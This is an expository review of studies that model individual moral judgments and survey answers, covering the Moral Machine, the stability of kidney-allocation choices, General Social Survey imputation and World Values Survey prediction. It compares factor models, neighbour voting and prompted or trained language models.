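All these versions of the hierarchical model add up feature values, so each feature counts the same whatever else is in the dilemma. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) looked for cases where this assumption fails. They used 15.2 million choices between two groups of pedestrians and ignored who had made them. They held out whole dilemmas instead of single answers, so the models had to predict choices in dilemmas they hadn't seen. An additive model with a value for each character and penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally predicted 75.6% of choices, and a neural network predicted 76.8%.

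The difference is small on average, but the additive model was badly wrong on some dilemmas. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), an earlier version of the work, gives these examples. In the first two, the car is heading for the pedestrian who is crossing illegally.

| Who is at risk | People who saved the first | Additive model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby crossing illegally, or cat crossing legally | 83% | 43% | 80% |
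| Old woman crossing legally, or girl crossing illegally | 34% | 64% | 32% |
| Man or boy, no crossing signal | 11% | 42% | 10% |

The additive model applies two penalties to the baby, one for crossing illegally and one because the car has to swerve to spare it. Together they outweigh the difference in value between a baby and a cat, so the model favors the cat. Most people evidently don't choose between a human and an animal based on who is crossing legally.

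Scientific regret minimization is a procedure for finding such patterns. Researchers fit a simple model and a neural network to the same data, look at the cases where the two disagree most, work out what those cases have in common, add it to the simple model as a new feature, and repeat. They compare the simple model with the network rather than with the raw answers because the simple model's largest errors on the raw answers are often noise. In the most extreme case, 99% of 649 people appeared to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats, while between 11% and 26% made the equivalent choice in 44 similar dilemmas. After four rounds, the simple model matched the network's accuracy of 76.8%.

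Some of the new features involve exceptions to exceptions. People favour humans over animals, but less so when the human is a criminal. They also seem to excuse children for crossing illegally, unless an adult is crossing with them. An additive model can't represent the adult's effect, because adding the same woman to both sides of a dilemma leaves its prediction unchanged. Agrawal and colleagues checked these patterns in preregistered experiments. People chose to save a criminal over a dog 11 to 28 percentage points less often than they chose to save other humans over a dog. Three of the four differences the researchers predicted for children with an adult also appeared.

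A pooled model makes the same prediction for everyone who faces a given dilemma, which limits how much better features can improve its accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues put the limit at 80.4%, by predicting each dilemma's most common answer. This is somewhat generous, since they computed it on the same answers it had to predict, so the prediction is always right for a dilemma with only one recorded answer. About a fifth of those answers went against the majority for their dilemma, and a model with personal weights might predict some of them.

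Researchers also can't easily find the exceptions from one person's answers. When Wojtowicz and colleagues added every pairwise combination of characters to their separate models, accuracy fell from 60.1% to 58.1%. A more promising approach would be to find the combinations that matter in pooled data, then use the hierarchical model to estimate how much each person cares about them.

### Fifteen dimensions for varied scenarios

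Car crashes cover a narrow range of moral questions, and their features are easier to list than those of a lie or a betrayal. Sivill tried the hierarchical model on a more varied set of 20 dilemmas, from coma patients to bear attacks, and had trouble choosing features for them. Accuracy fell when the model used more than seven features, and the fitting procedure failed with eleven.

*How To Understand Your Morality, Using Data* (Over and Greenberg, 2025) used much more data per person. Over and Greenberg work at Clearer Thinking, which makes online tools for self-reflection. They asked 359 Americans to rate the immorality of about 130 scenarios each, out of 323, on a scale from 0 to 5. Two language models rated how far each scenario involved each of 38 moral principles, such as dishonesty or disrespect for authority, and a human settled their larger disagreements. Over and Greenberg then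 fitted a separate regression for each participant, without using other participants' ratings, and cut the list of principles to 15 dimensions.

On held-out ratings, the median R² was 0.47 and the mean was 0.38. R² is the share of the variation in one person's ratings that the predictions account for. The lower mean indicates that the model did much worse for some people. As with any measure computed across one person's questions, part of the score may come from judgments that nearly everyone shares. Comparing the predictions with each scenario's average rating would show how much the personal weights add, but Over and Greenberg don't do this.

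More than half the participants had nonzero weights on eight or fewer of the 15 dimensions, and nobody had them on more than 13. Over and Greenberg, in their longer *Research Report*, take this as a sign that people rely on different principles, but they note that the dimensions overlap, so someone can care about honesty and still get a weight of zero for it. The fitting method is another reason for caution, because it removes any dimension with a negative weight and refits the rest. A dimension with no influence on a person's ratings would still get a positive weight about half the time, and one with a small influence could easily be removed. Eight is therefore a reasonable guide to how many dimensions the predictions need, but it doesn't reliably measure how many principles a person holds.

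The disagreements do follow the dimensions in some cases. In one scenario, Poe eats their dog after a car has killed it. The average rating was 4.2 among people with positive weights on both impurity and social taboos, and 1.5 among the 15 people with zero weight on both. Some of that gap may be circular, because the ratings of this scenario could have helped set the weights.

Named dimensions have two advantages over factors learned from answers. Researchers already know what a weight on dishonesty means, whereas they have to interpret a learned factor after fitting the model. And once someone has rated a new scenario on the 15 dimensions, the model can predict a participant's judgment of it before anyone has answered it. But the model can use only the dimensions on the list. If Ana and Chloe both object to eating the dog because they have dogs, and no dimension covers that, separate regressions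 can't pick up what they have in common. A factor model could learn it from their other answers about pets, even if nobody had thought to name it.

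## Who should get the kidney: the same moral question asked again

The Moral Machine models were tested on dilemmas that each person saw once, so some of the models' errors may come from people who would have answered differently the next day. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of instability by asking people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeating some of the questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks.

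### Ten sessions in two weeks

Boerstler and colleagues ran two studies. In the first, participants saw how many decades of life each patient would gain, how many children depended on them, how much they used to drink and how many serious crimes they had committed. In the second, participants saw each patient's years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity.

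Each session had 60 comparisons, most of them random. Six were repeated in every session, three chosen to be easy and three to divide people. To make repeats harder to recognize, the order of the features changed and the patients swapped sides at random. The second study showed each repeated comparison twice per session, so each person could answer it up to 20 times. The analysis covers the people who gave at least 300 answers, who were 19 of the 30 recruited for the first study and 52 of the 82 recruited for the second.

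People chose their own usual patient about 99% of the time on the easy comparisons, 86% to 88% of the time on the controversial comparisons in the second study, and 90% of the time on the only comparison in the first study that actually divided people. So 10% to 14% of answers on those controversial comparisons went against the person's usual choice, although Boerstler and colleagues report 10–18% in their abstract. Some people split their answers evenly and others never changed. Only five of the 52 were perfectly consistent on all six comparisons.

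These rates differ from the rate of disagreement on a retest. Someone who chooses patient A eight times out of ten counts as 80% stable, but two of those ten answers picked at random will differ 36% of the time. The reported averages and standard deviations imply that two answers from the same person to a controversial comparison in the second study would agree about 80% of the time. The stability measure also overstates the consistency of people with no preference, since someone who tossed a coin for all 20 answers would score about 59% on average.

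Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. On the controversial comparisons, people took an average of 11 to 14 seconds when they went against their usual choice, compared with 9 to 10 when they kept to it, and leaving out quick answers didn't raise stability. The amount of information doesn't seem to explain the changes either. People were 99% consistent on one easy comparison where the patients differed on all five features, four of which favored the same patient.

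Answers tended to be less stable when the choice was close. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's weights on the features and used them to score both patients. On the controversial comparisons, stability correlated 0.43 with the gap between the two scores.

### What this does to a model fitted to one session

Suppose Ana's weights never change, and the sigmoid model used for the Moral Machine gives the probability p that she chooses a given patient. The last column shows p(1 − p), which measures how much one answer reveals about her weights, other things being equal.

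| Gap in value between the patients | How often Ana makes her usual choice | Information from one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57% | 0.24 |
| 1.8 | 86% | 0.12 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 0.01 |

The middle column also gives the highest test accuracy a model can expect to reach. At a gap of 1.8, which produces about the same stability as the controversial comparisons, a model with exactly the right weights would still get 14% of Ana's answers wrong.

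The last column shows why the fitted weights are noisy. Easy comparisons give repeatable answers but reveal little about the weights, because many different sets of weights predict the same choice. An answer at a gap of 0.3 carries about 25 times as much information as one at 4.6, but the person is far more likely to reverse it when asked again on another day. With only 60 answers per session, a few reversals can change the estimates noticeably.

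Errors in the weights matter most when the choice is close. Suppose they shift every gap by 0.5 against the patient Ana prefers. A gap of 1.8 shrinks to 1.3, and the model still picks her preferred patient, but a gap of 0.3 becomes −0.2, and the model picks the wrong one. Accuracy on the close choice falls only from 57% to 43%, because Ana often picks that patient herself, but a system that allocated kidneys using these weights would choose the wrong patient every time it faced this choice.

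Boerstler and colleagues looked for this effect by fitting a separate model to each session and comparing the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average. For comparison, they generated sessions of answers from a fixed rule that never makes a mistake, and models fitted to those sessions agreed on 89%. The small amount of data alone would therefore be expected to produce more than half of the disagreement between a person's models.

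Models of different people agreed on 73% of pairs, so people seem to agree with themselves barely more than with strangers. But the comparison is uneven, because the models of different people used data from all of each person's sessions, which made them less noisy, and because nearly everyone agrees on many of the pairs.

Boerstler and colleagues take the shortfall from 89% to 80% as evidence that people change how they decide between sessions. It could equally come from people like Ana, whose weights are fixed but whose answers vary.

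### Four hundred people, three to five sessions

The same group then studied a larger sample in *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), using eight patient features and up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Each session again had 60 comparisons, with six repeated twice. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and only 132 completed all five. If the people who dropped out were less careful, the results understate instability in the full sample.

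On average, 6% to 20% of answers went against a person's usual choice, depending on the comparison. The rate was lowest when seven of the eight features favored the same patient. Answers were again less stable when the choice was closer. This time the weights came only from comparisons that were not repeated, so a person's inconsistent answers to a repeated comparison couldn't affect the estimate of how close it was.

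Keswani and colleagues also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session. Agreement between a person's models, corrected for chance, fell as the time between sessions grew, but only slightly (a correlation of −0.12). They then split people at the median on both the stability of their answers and the stability of their models:

- 147 people were stable on both. Over the sessions they relied more and more on their single most important feature.
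- 153 were unstable on both. They used the most features, and the estimated importance of those features changed a lot between sessions.
- 104 were stable on one measure and not the other.

For the group that was unstable on both, the paper reports a correlation of 0.74 between session number and the total shift in the model. This is not strong evidence of drift, because the total adds up squared changes from one session to the next and so can only grow, even if the estimates are bouncing around a fixed point. The −0.12 is better evidence of lasting change, but it is small.

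Instability made people's answers harder to predict. When neural networks learned from 80% of a person's answers and predicted the rest, one type had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. Keswani and colleagues then trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. In three of four cases, errors for the unstable group increased significantly with the number of questions since training.

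The increase over time was smaller than the difference between the groups. In the regression for models trained on the first session (taking its logarithms as natural), errors for the unstable group rise from about 24% to about 31% after 240 more questions, and errors for the stable group rise from 14% to 17%. Most of the unstable group's extra error is there from the start, so over two weeks drift seems to be a smaller problem than noise and complicated decision rules.

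In all four of the study's groups, a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on half of everybody's answers made more errors than the individual models. The Moral Machine results went the other way, with models fitted to one person at a time doing much worse than a pooled model. The tasks differ, but so does the amount of data, which was about 69 choices per person for the Moral Machine and 180 to 300 in this study.

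### Change of mind or noise

When someone answers the same question differently, how a model should use the answers depends on whether the person changed their mind or made a random error. The model should drop Dev's old answers if Dev has reconsidered whether past crimes should count, but average over all of Dev's answers if they differ only because Dev was tired on Tuesday.

Retest agreement alone can't show whether people's answers vary at random or their views have changed permanently. Agreement would be 82% if everyone picked patient A with probability 0.9 each time, but also if 18% of people permanently switched sides between the sessions and everyone else gave the same answer twice. In a third session, half of the people who had changed their answer would change it back in the first case, and none would in the second.

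In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) asked 241 people, nearly all British, to rate the same six dilemmas three times, about a week apart. In each dilemma, an agent could sacrifice one person to save others. Rehren compared the results with earlier data on two questionnaires about general moral principles. A reversal is a rating that crosses the midpoint of the scale.

| Judgments | Time between waves | Correlation | Reversals |
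|---|---|---|---|
| Six sacrificial dilemmas | 6–8 days | 0.67, then 0.74 | 14%, then 12% |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | about 2.5 years | 0.68–0.73 | 13–20% |
| Same people, next wave | about 1 year | 0.73–0.83 | 10–15% |
| Moral Foundations, two other samples | about a month | 0.46–0.82 | not given |
| Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire | a month | 0.66–0.87 | not given |

Each questionnaire's range covers its moral domains, such as harm or loyalty. Answers to dilemmas designed to be hard were about as stable as answers to statements of principle, although individual dilemmas varied. Only 6% of people reversed their view on killing a patient for their organs, compared with up to 20% on diverting poisonous gas. The correlations over 2.5 years are no lower than most of those over a week or a month. They should have been much lower if people were steadily changing their minds.

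The third wave supports this. People who had reversed a judgment between the first two waves had 7.6 times the odds of reversing it again, which returned them to their original side. Shifts in ratings also tended to be undone, with a slope of −0.39 when the second shift was regressed on the first. If each rating were a fixed opinion plus a temporary disturbance unique to that wave, the slope would be −0.5, because the disturbance in the second wave affects the two shifts in opposite directions. If all changes were lasting and unrelated to each other, the slope would be zero. On this simple model, the share of variation in shifts that comes from temporary disturbances is twice the size of the slope, or about 78% for the dilemmas and about 64% for the Moral Foundations data, where the slope was −0.32.

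Rehren points out that this can't rule out changes made for reasons, since someone might reconsider twice and return to their original judgment. People who scored higher on a scale of open-minded thinking were no more likely to reverse their judgments, which is some further evidence against changes made for reasons. Repeated answers alone may never show whether a particular person had a reason for changing their judgment. Keswani and colleagues saw people using fewer features in later sessions, but could not tell whether those people had worked out what they cared about or were just getting tired.

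Some temporary changes in people's answers also have causes other than accidental errors. In *Temporal variability in moral value judgement*, Surdina and Sanborn (2017) gave students the Moral Foundations Questionnaire six times in one sitting of about 25 minutes, and analysed the answers of 66 of them. The students answered with a slider, which made it hard to repeat an earlier answer from memory. Their answers moved only a little, but answers about harm and fairness tended to move together, as did answers about loyalty, authority and purity. Separate accidental errors on each question wouldn't produce that pattern.

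If moral judgments do vary with something like a mood, answers from the same sitting share it. Held-out answers from the sitting used to fit the model should therefore be easier to predict than answers given on another day. The shifts in this small student sample suggest that the advantage is slight, but testing on a later session would avoid it.

### Do people apply fixed weights at all?

All the kidney models so far treat a decision as the output of a fixed rule, usually a weighted sum. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation and concluded that such rules miss much of how people make these decisions. Each participant judged three pairs of patients and explained the choices aloud.

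Ten of the 20 people interviewed used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature. One considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether there is one child or two. Some thought time on the waiting list mattered only after about five years. Others ignored small differences, or counted dependents only if the patient was young enough to have young children. Four changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature was relevant. One first said that working hours shouldn't matter, then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some of them said more information could change their decision.

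Fixed weights can reproduce some of this behavior. A strict order of priorities, such as years of life first and dependents only to break ties, is equivalent to a weighted sum in which the first weight is large enough to outweigh everything else. A threshold can be a feature, such as "has any dependents". One participant reported giving the waiting list more weight when the patients were otherwise similar, but the waiting list would also decide more of those cases under fixed weights. Ignoring small differences and counting dependents only for young patients require extra terms, and no fixed rule can represent a person who changes rules halfway through.

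Many participants said that weighing up the features was the closest of five descriptions of how they might have decided, though they could give only relative weights. People's accounts of their decisions may also be unreliable. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, the people with the most stable answers named more features as important than their choices seemed to depend on.

The best argument for simple models is that extra terms must be estimated from the same few noisy answers. In the Moral Machine data, adding a term for every pair of characters to individuals' models made their predictions worse. Boerstler and colleagues found that adding each patient's raw feature values to a model that already used the differences between patients did not improve the fit. This is weak evidence against thresholds, though, because a linear term can't represent a threshold.

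With three comparisons per person, the interviews can't show whether a richer model would predict better. They do suggest specific terms to add, and researchers could test whether those terms improve predictions of answers from a later session. Accuracy may not be enough for a system meant to decide on someone's behalf. Keswani and colleagues argue that people will trust such a system only if it also reaches its decisions in a way they recognize, and one participant worried that AI systems "don't think like me."

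## The General Social Survey: matrix factorization against language models

The kidney studies collected hundreds of answers from each person about a single kind of decision. The General Social Survey covers far more topics, with a changing set of questions and a new sample of American adults in each wave. *AI-Augmented Surveys*, by Kim and Lee, uses 68,846 people's answers to 3,699 questions from the survey's 33 waves between 1972 and 2021. About two-thirds of the questions concern opinions, and most of the others concern behavior. Judging by the size of the test sets, the average respondent answered about 210 questions, or under 6% of the total. Sixty percent of the questions appeared in only one year.

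Kim and Lee reduced every answer to yes or no. They counted "agree" and "strongly agree" as yes, and "neither" and all disagreement as no. Where the options were "too little", "about right" and "too much", only "too little" counted as yes. The results therefore don't show how well the model would predict the original answers, such as whether someone agreed or strongly agreed.

### Words, people and years

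The model describes each answer with three lists of 50 numbers, or vectors:

- The question's vector comes from its wording. Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023, turns the text into 4,096 numbers, and a trainable layer condenses them to 50. Alpaca itself is frozen, meaning that training doesn't change it.
- The respondent's vector starts out random, and training adjusts it to fit that person's recorded answers. It does the same job as the person's scores in a factor model.
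- The year's vector also starts out random, and training adjusts it to fit the answers from that wave.

The model joins the three vectors into one list of 150 numbers, x₀, and passes it through three "cross layers". Each layer computes

next x = x₀ ⊙ (W · x + b) + x

where x is the layer's input, W and b are learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The first layer produces products of pairs of numbers, and each later layer can include one more number in the product. Unlike a plain factor model, this one can also multiply in the year, so Ben's conservatism could affect a prediction about vaccine mandates strongly in 2021 and hardly at all in 1995. Ordinary neural network layers and a sigmoid then turn the result into the probability of a yes.

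Kim and Lee compared this model with matrix factorization, also with 50 factors, and with multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE), a standard way to fill gaps in surveys. MICE uses regression to predict the answers to each question from the answers to the others, fills in the missing answers, and repeats this until the predictions stabilize.

### Three tests

In each test, Kim and Lee hid a tenth of the data at a time until they had predicted all of it. They hid either individual answers, all the answers to a question in one year, or all the answers to a question in every year. These are the resulting AUCs:

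| What was hidden | Kim and Lee's model | Matrix factorization | MICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.780 |
| A question in one year | 0.862 | 0.807 | 0.727 |
| A question in every year | 0.701 | cannot predict | cannot predict |

The language model adds very little when only individual answers are missing. Matrix factorization is slightly more accurate, at 78.4% against 78.3%. Other people's answers already show how a question relates to the rest of the survey, more reliably than its wording could. MICE probably scores lower than it should, because Kim and Lee averaged five random yes-or-no draws for each missing answer. The average can take only six values, so it ranks people less precisely than the underlying probabilities would.

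The choice of language model mattered much more for unasked questions than for missing individual answers. With individual answers missing, AUC was between 0.860 and 0.868 for all three language models that Kim and Lee tried. On unasked questions, where there are no answers to learn from and the model has only the question's wording, AUC ranged from 0.573 for RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller model, to 0.701 for Alpaca.

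When a question is missing for one year, a factor model can still learn its loadings from other years. The model's larger deficit here may come partly from the version Kim and Lee used, which predicts each answer as the product of scores and loadings, without the separate question average that recommender systems usually include. Without that average, regularization pulls predictions for rarely asked questions toward zero, which represents a "no" answer. When the training data included a question in only one other year, factorization's estimate of the share of people saying yes was off by an average of 21.5 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for the language-based model. A factor model with question averages would make a fairer comparison.

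In a separate comparison, Kim and Lee also gave matrix factorization the questions' wording, but this didn't improve its predictions. With individual answers missing, AUC was 0.853 or 0.854 with the wording and 0.856 without it. With a year missing, every method scored lower than in the table above. Matrix factorization's AUC was 0.723 with the wording and 0.728 without it, while Kim and Lee's own model reached 0.829. So that model's advantage seems to depend on how it uses the text, and perhaps on parts of the network that have little to do with text.

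The random gaps in the first test are also easier to fill than many real ones. When Kim and Lee hid the answers that people were most likely to skip, as predicted from other information about them, AUC fell to about 0.82 for their model and 0.79 for factorization. This test still didn't cover people who refuse to answer a question because of their view on it.

### How much of the score is about the person

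These AUCs pool all the questions, so part of each score comes from predicting which answers are popular. Kim and Lee took a model with an AUC of 0.857 on missing years and shuffled the respondents' vectors, so that each prediction used the right question and year but the wrong person. AUC fell only to 0.720, and accuracy fell from 76.6% to 66.0%.

Always predicting a question's most common answer would probably do better than 66%, because a stranger's views add noise. Knowing the person therefore adds at most about 11 points of accuracy here. Marble and Tyler's one-factor model gained 7 or 8 points over the most common answer on far fewer questions.

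The 0.701 on unasked questions is less impressive given that it is below the 0.720 obtained with the right question but the wrong person. The two tests cover somewhat different questions, but knowing how many people agree with a statement seems to help prediction about as much as everything the model can infer from the wording and the person's other answers. The model's predicted share of yes answers was within five points of the true share for only 17.5% of unasked questions, compared with 73.6% for missing years.

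Even 0.701 may be too optimistic for a new topic. The survey contains many near-duplicate questions, including two versions of a statement about same-sex marriage that differ by one word. When one was hidden, the other could remain in the training data. Kim and Lee acknowledge that they tested only questions related to others in the survey, and that attitudes to a topic like K-pop could be harder to predict.

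### Prompting instead of training

Kim and Lee also prompted GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer as particular respondents from the 2018 survey.

| Information in the prompt | GPT-4o accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Flash accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen personal characteristics | 63.8% | 65.5% |
| The same, plus ten random answers | 64.4% | 65.6% |
| The same, plus the ten most relevant answers | 70.3% | 70.1% |

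Their trained model reached 78.7% on that year's missing answers. Much stronger language models have since replaced both prompted models, so the gap is now mainly of historical interest. The trained model had also seen far more data, including other people's answers to the target question. On unasked questions it reached only 67.2%, less than GPT-4o with ten relevant answers. That comparison favors GPT-4o, because Kim and Lee used people's answers to the target question to choose those ten.

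A few relevant answers also help a newer model. In *Aplaud*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 either a respondent's profile alone or the profile with the person's five most relevant earlier answers. Adding the answers raised accuracy by 4 to 12 percentage points on five sets of survey questions. On the General Social Survey items, accuracy rose from 46.9% to 51.1%. These figures are lower than Kim and Lee's because Li and colleagues kept the original answer options.

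They also trained smaller models, some with extra parameters for each person. The best result on the General Social Survey items, 56.5%, came from a model trained on everybody's answers without those parameters. This is weak evidence against training a model for each person, because four similar models scored only 41% to 45% and the personal versions did better on most of the other surveys.

### Who is harder to predict

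Kim and Lee's model predicts some groups of Americans less well than others. The differences are similar for matrix factorization, as these AUCs for individual missing answers show.

| Group | Kim and Lee's model | Matrix factorization |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.872 | 0.860 |
| Black | 0.854 | 0.843 |
| Other races | 0.849 | 0.838 |
| Less than high school | 0.853 | 0.839 |
| Graduate degree | 0.888 | 0.876 |
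| Independent | 0.860 | 0.849 |
| Strong Democrat | 0.868 | 0.856 |
| Strong Republican | 0.876 | 0.863 |

The gaps can't be mainly due to language models learning from text that may represent some groups poorly, because matrix factorization uses no text. Kim and Lee suggest that opinions are less closely connected in the groups that are harder to predict. This fits Lauderdale and colleagues' finding that ideology explains less of the variation among people who know less about politics.

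The gaps have at least two other possible causes. Black respondents make up about 14% of the sample, so the model mostly learns how opinions go together among white respondents. Some groups may also give less consistent answers, but Kim and Lee can't test this because their data contain only one interview with each person. Whatever the cause, the gaps would matter if predictions replaced people's own votes or wishes.

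Without a retest, nobody knows how close 78% accuracy is to the limit either. The retest agreement that Park and colleagues measured on the same survey is probably lower than that limit, because people would repeat their answers more often if "agree" and "strongly agree" counted as the same answer.

### Which questions are easier

Questions that nearly everybody answers the same way had higher AUCs than divisive ones. Questions more strongly linked to political ideology were also easier to predict, but the strength of that link accounted for only about 5% of the differences in AUC between questions. The model did well on private prayer, traditional gender roles and suicide, which all had little connection with ideology, so opinions can evidently form predictable patterns that ideology doesn't explain.

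The model also failed on some highly ideological questions. Its AUC was 0.510, barely better than chance, when predicting where people placed themselves on a left–right scale, even though their answers correlated 0.47 with their ideology on another question. Ranking people by that other answer alone would give an AUC of roughly 0.75. The survey therefore contained a good predictor for this question, although Kim and Lee suggest that questions like it depend on attitudes the rest of the survey doesn't capture.

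A more likely explanation is that the model couldn't determine which answer counted as yes. It receives the question's text, but a left–right scale has no natural yes. If it has few or no answers from other years, it has little or no basis for inferring the direction. The same problem could affect a question about whether the police treat white people or Latinos better, where AUC was 0.568.

A statement's wording can cause poor predictions even when its direction is clear. AUC was 0.797 for "I consider myself pro-choice" but 0.388 for "I consider myself pro-life", so the model tended to rank people in the wrong order on the second statement. The two sentences are nearly identical, so their vectors may be similar even though people who agree with one usually reject the other.

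### Predictions that are too uniform

The model captures differences between groups fairly well but understates the variation within most of them. This is partly because Kim and Lee rounded each predicted probability to the more likely answer before they measured variation within groups. If everyone in a group has a 70% chance of saying yes, rounding predicts that they all say yes.

Rounding makes sense for guessing one person's answer, but it distorts population statistics. Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) measured this distortion in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, using more than 5 million filled-in answers from American and German surveys. They took 500 respondents at a time, deleted half of the answers to one question, and filled the gaps either with standard methods or by prompting language models with examples from similar respondents. They then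 checked whether the completed data preserved the original relationship between that opinion and political ideology.

The best prompted model had about the same typical error as MICE, but its 95% confidence intervals contained the original value only 88% to 91% of the time, falling to 76% on one survey topic, compared with 88% to 96% for MICE. One statistical method was among the best at predicting individual answers but had some of the largest errors in estimating the relationship with ideology. Holtdirk and colleagues note that Kim and Lee compared their model with MICE only on predicting individual answers. The model's higher AUC is good evidence that it is better at predicting Ana's missing answer, but doesn't show that it is better for analyzing a survey with missing answers.

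### Matching similar wording

A language model might predict well just by finding a similar question that the person has already answered. According to the semantic theory of survey response, answers correlate largely because questions have similar meanings. If Ana says she would trust a self-driving car, predicting that she would also use one requires little insight into her values.

In *LLMs as survey respondents*, Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026) tested how well three language models could predict some of a person's survey answers from the others. They used a survey of 500 people with 22 questions about automated cars, and a survey of 426 people with 21 questions about light electric vehicles. They gave the models about 20%, 50% or 80% of each person's answers and had them predict the rest. At 20%, the models had only about four answers per person.

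The two baselines use only similarity of wording and don't learn from other people's answers. They combine each statement with each possible answer to form a sentence, turn the sentences into vectors, and choose the answer whose sentence is closest to one the person has already endorsed. One baseline uses vectors from SBERT, an older language model, and the other uses Gemini's.

Agreement was measured by weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement and gives partial credit for near misses. With half of the answers known, the baselines scored between 0.34 and 0.41 on the two surveys. In a smaller check with 100 people and the same share of answers known, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 0.62, GPT-5.6 Luna 0.57 and Mistral 4 Small 0.54. Similar wording alone therefore predicts a fair amount, but the language models usually predict better.

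The language models' advantage over the baselines depended on the survey and on how many of a person's answers were known. In the survey on automated cars, all three models beat both baselines at every share of known answers tested. In the survey on light electric vehicles, no model was clearly ahead of the baselines with 20% of the answers known, two were with 50%, and only Gemini 3.7 Flash was with 80%.

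Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl suggest that the models fall back on general similarity of meaning when they have little else to use. Equal scores don't prove this, since the models and baselines could be getting different answers right. The automated-car data are public and may have been in the models' training data, while the other survey is not available online. That could explain some of the difference between the surveys.

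The study has no baseline that uses other respondents' answers. A factor model could have learned from hundreds of people which opinions about vehicles go together, including opinions worded very differently. With only four answers from each person, even predicting each question's most common answer might have been hard to beat.

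## The World Values Survey: similar people against prompted models

The World Values Survey asks people around the world about religion, politics, trust, family and what they consider morally justifiable. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) uses the survey to compare prompting a language model with a person's other answers against looking up what similar people said. Looking up similar people predicted the person's answers about ten percentage points more accurately.

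Jiang and colleagues' dataset, IndieValueCatalog, covers 93,279 people from more than 70 countries and 253 questions, of which the average person answered 242. They rewrote each possible answer as a first-person statement, such as "I feel very secure these days." The graded version has nearly four statements per question. The two-sided version merges statements on the same side, such as "very secure" and "quite secure", which leaves slightly more than two per question.

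The test used 800 people, chosen for a balanced mix of backgrounds, and 39 hidden questions, three from each of 13 topics. The models received 50 to 200 of each person's other answers. The test was then repeated with two more sets of hidden questions. Other questions on the same topics stayed visible, so no topic was entirely new. The language models date from 2024.

| Method | Uses other people's answers to the hidden question | Two-sided accuracy | Graded accuracy |
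|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | no | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| Most common answer worldwide | yes | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o, told nothing about the person | no | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | no | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's answers | no | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Majority among the 24 most similar people | yes | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on others' answers | yes | 74.7% | 60.6% |

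None of the ten prompted models beat the most common answer on the two-sided statements. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 64.7%.

### Voting among similar people

The neighbour method is a recommender system without factors. To predict Ana's answer to a hidden question, it takes four steps:

1. Take Ana's 200 known answers.
2. For each of the roughly 92,000 people outside the test group, count how many of those answers they share with Ana.
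3. Keep the 24 people with the most matches.
4. Predict whichever answer to the hidden question is most common among them.

Copying the single most similar person gave 69.8%, because that person's answer reflects their own quirks and wavering as well as what they share with Ana. A majority vote cancels out much of this individual noise. Jiang and colleagues chose a group size of 24 because it gave the best result on the test itself. This is normally bad practice, but it makes little difference here, since every group size from 9 to 35 scored within half a point of 73.7%.

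The method gives every matching answer the same weight, so agreeing with Ana about banks counts as much as agreeing with her about God, even when the hidden question is about prayer. A factor model would learn which answers matter. The method also needs a lot of people. With a random pool of 1,600, accuracy fell to 70.4% because the closest matches were less similar.

The neighbour method still beats a prompted model, mainly because it uses other people's answers to the hidden question. With no information about the person, GPT-4o scored ten points below simply predicting the most common answer, so it was poor at predicting how people in general would respond. Giving it 200 of the person's answers added 8.7 points, almost exactly what the neighbour method gains over the most common answer. This doesn't prove that GPT-4o uses personal information equally well, because anyone's 200 answers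 would also provide some information about how people usually respond. Giving it a different person's answers would separate the two effects, but Jiang and colleagues don't report such a test.

The prompted Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.3% with 200 answers, and training on other respondents raised this to 74.7%. Trained on 1,600 examples for each question, the model beat the neighbour method with a pool of 1,600 by more than four points, but it had more data overall because it also learned from examples of the other 252 questions. Jiang and colleagues didn't test a factor model. That would be the natural next comparison, since matrix factorization nearly matched a trained language-based model on missing answers in the General Social Survey.

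Some of the neighbour method's success may come from finding people in the same country. The most common answer worldwide is a weak baseline for a survey that covers both very religious and very secular countries, and Jiang and colleagues don't report the most common answer within each country. Their version of Llama trained only on demographics (31 background questions, including country) reached 67.4%, and a version trained on the same number of examples with people's own answers reached 73.5%. These results are about 2.5 and 8.5 points above the worldwide baseline. The demographic figure is probably too low, because 800 examples per question spread over 70 countries leave only about 11 per country.

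The prompted GPT-4o scored about as well with demographics as with 50 of the person's answers, which gave 60.6%. Adding demographics to the answers made no statistically significant difference. On the graded statements, however, GPT-4o did better with demographics than with 200 answers.

### Ethical values

The questions on ethical values include whether it is justifiable to claim government benefits without being entitled to them, or to avoid paying a fare. Random guessing gets 50% of these answers right. GPT-4o predicted 65.5% correctly with no information about the person and 77.8% with 200 of the person's answers. GPT-4o mini did slightly better, at 79.4%.

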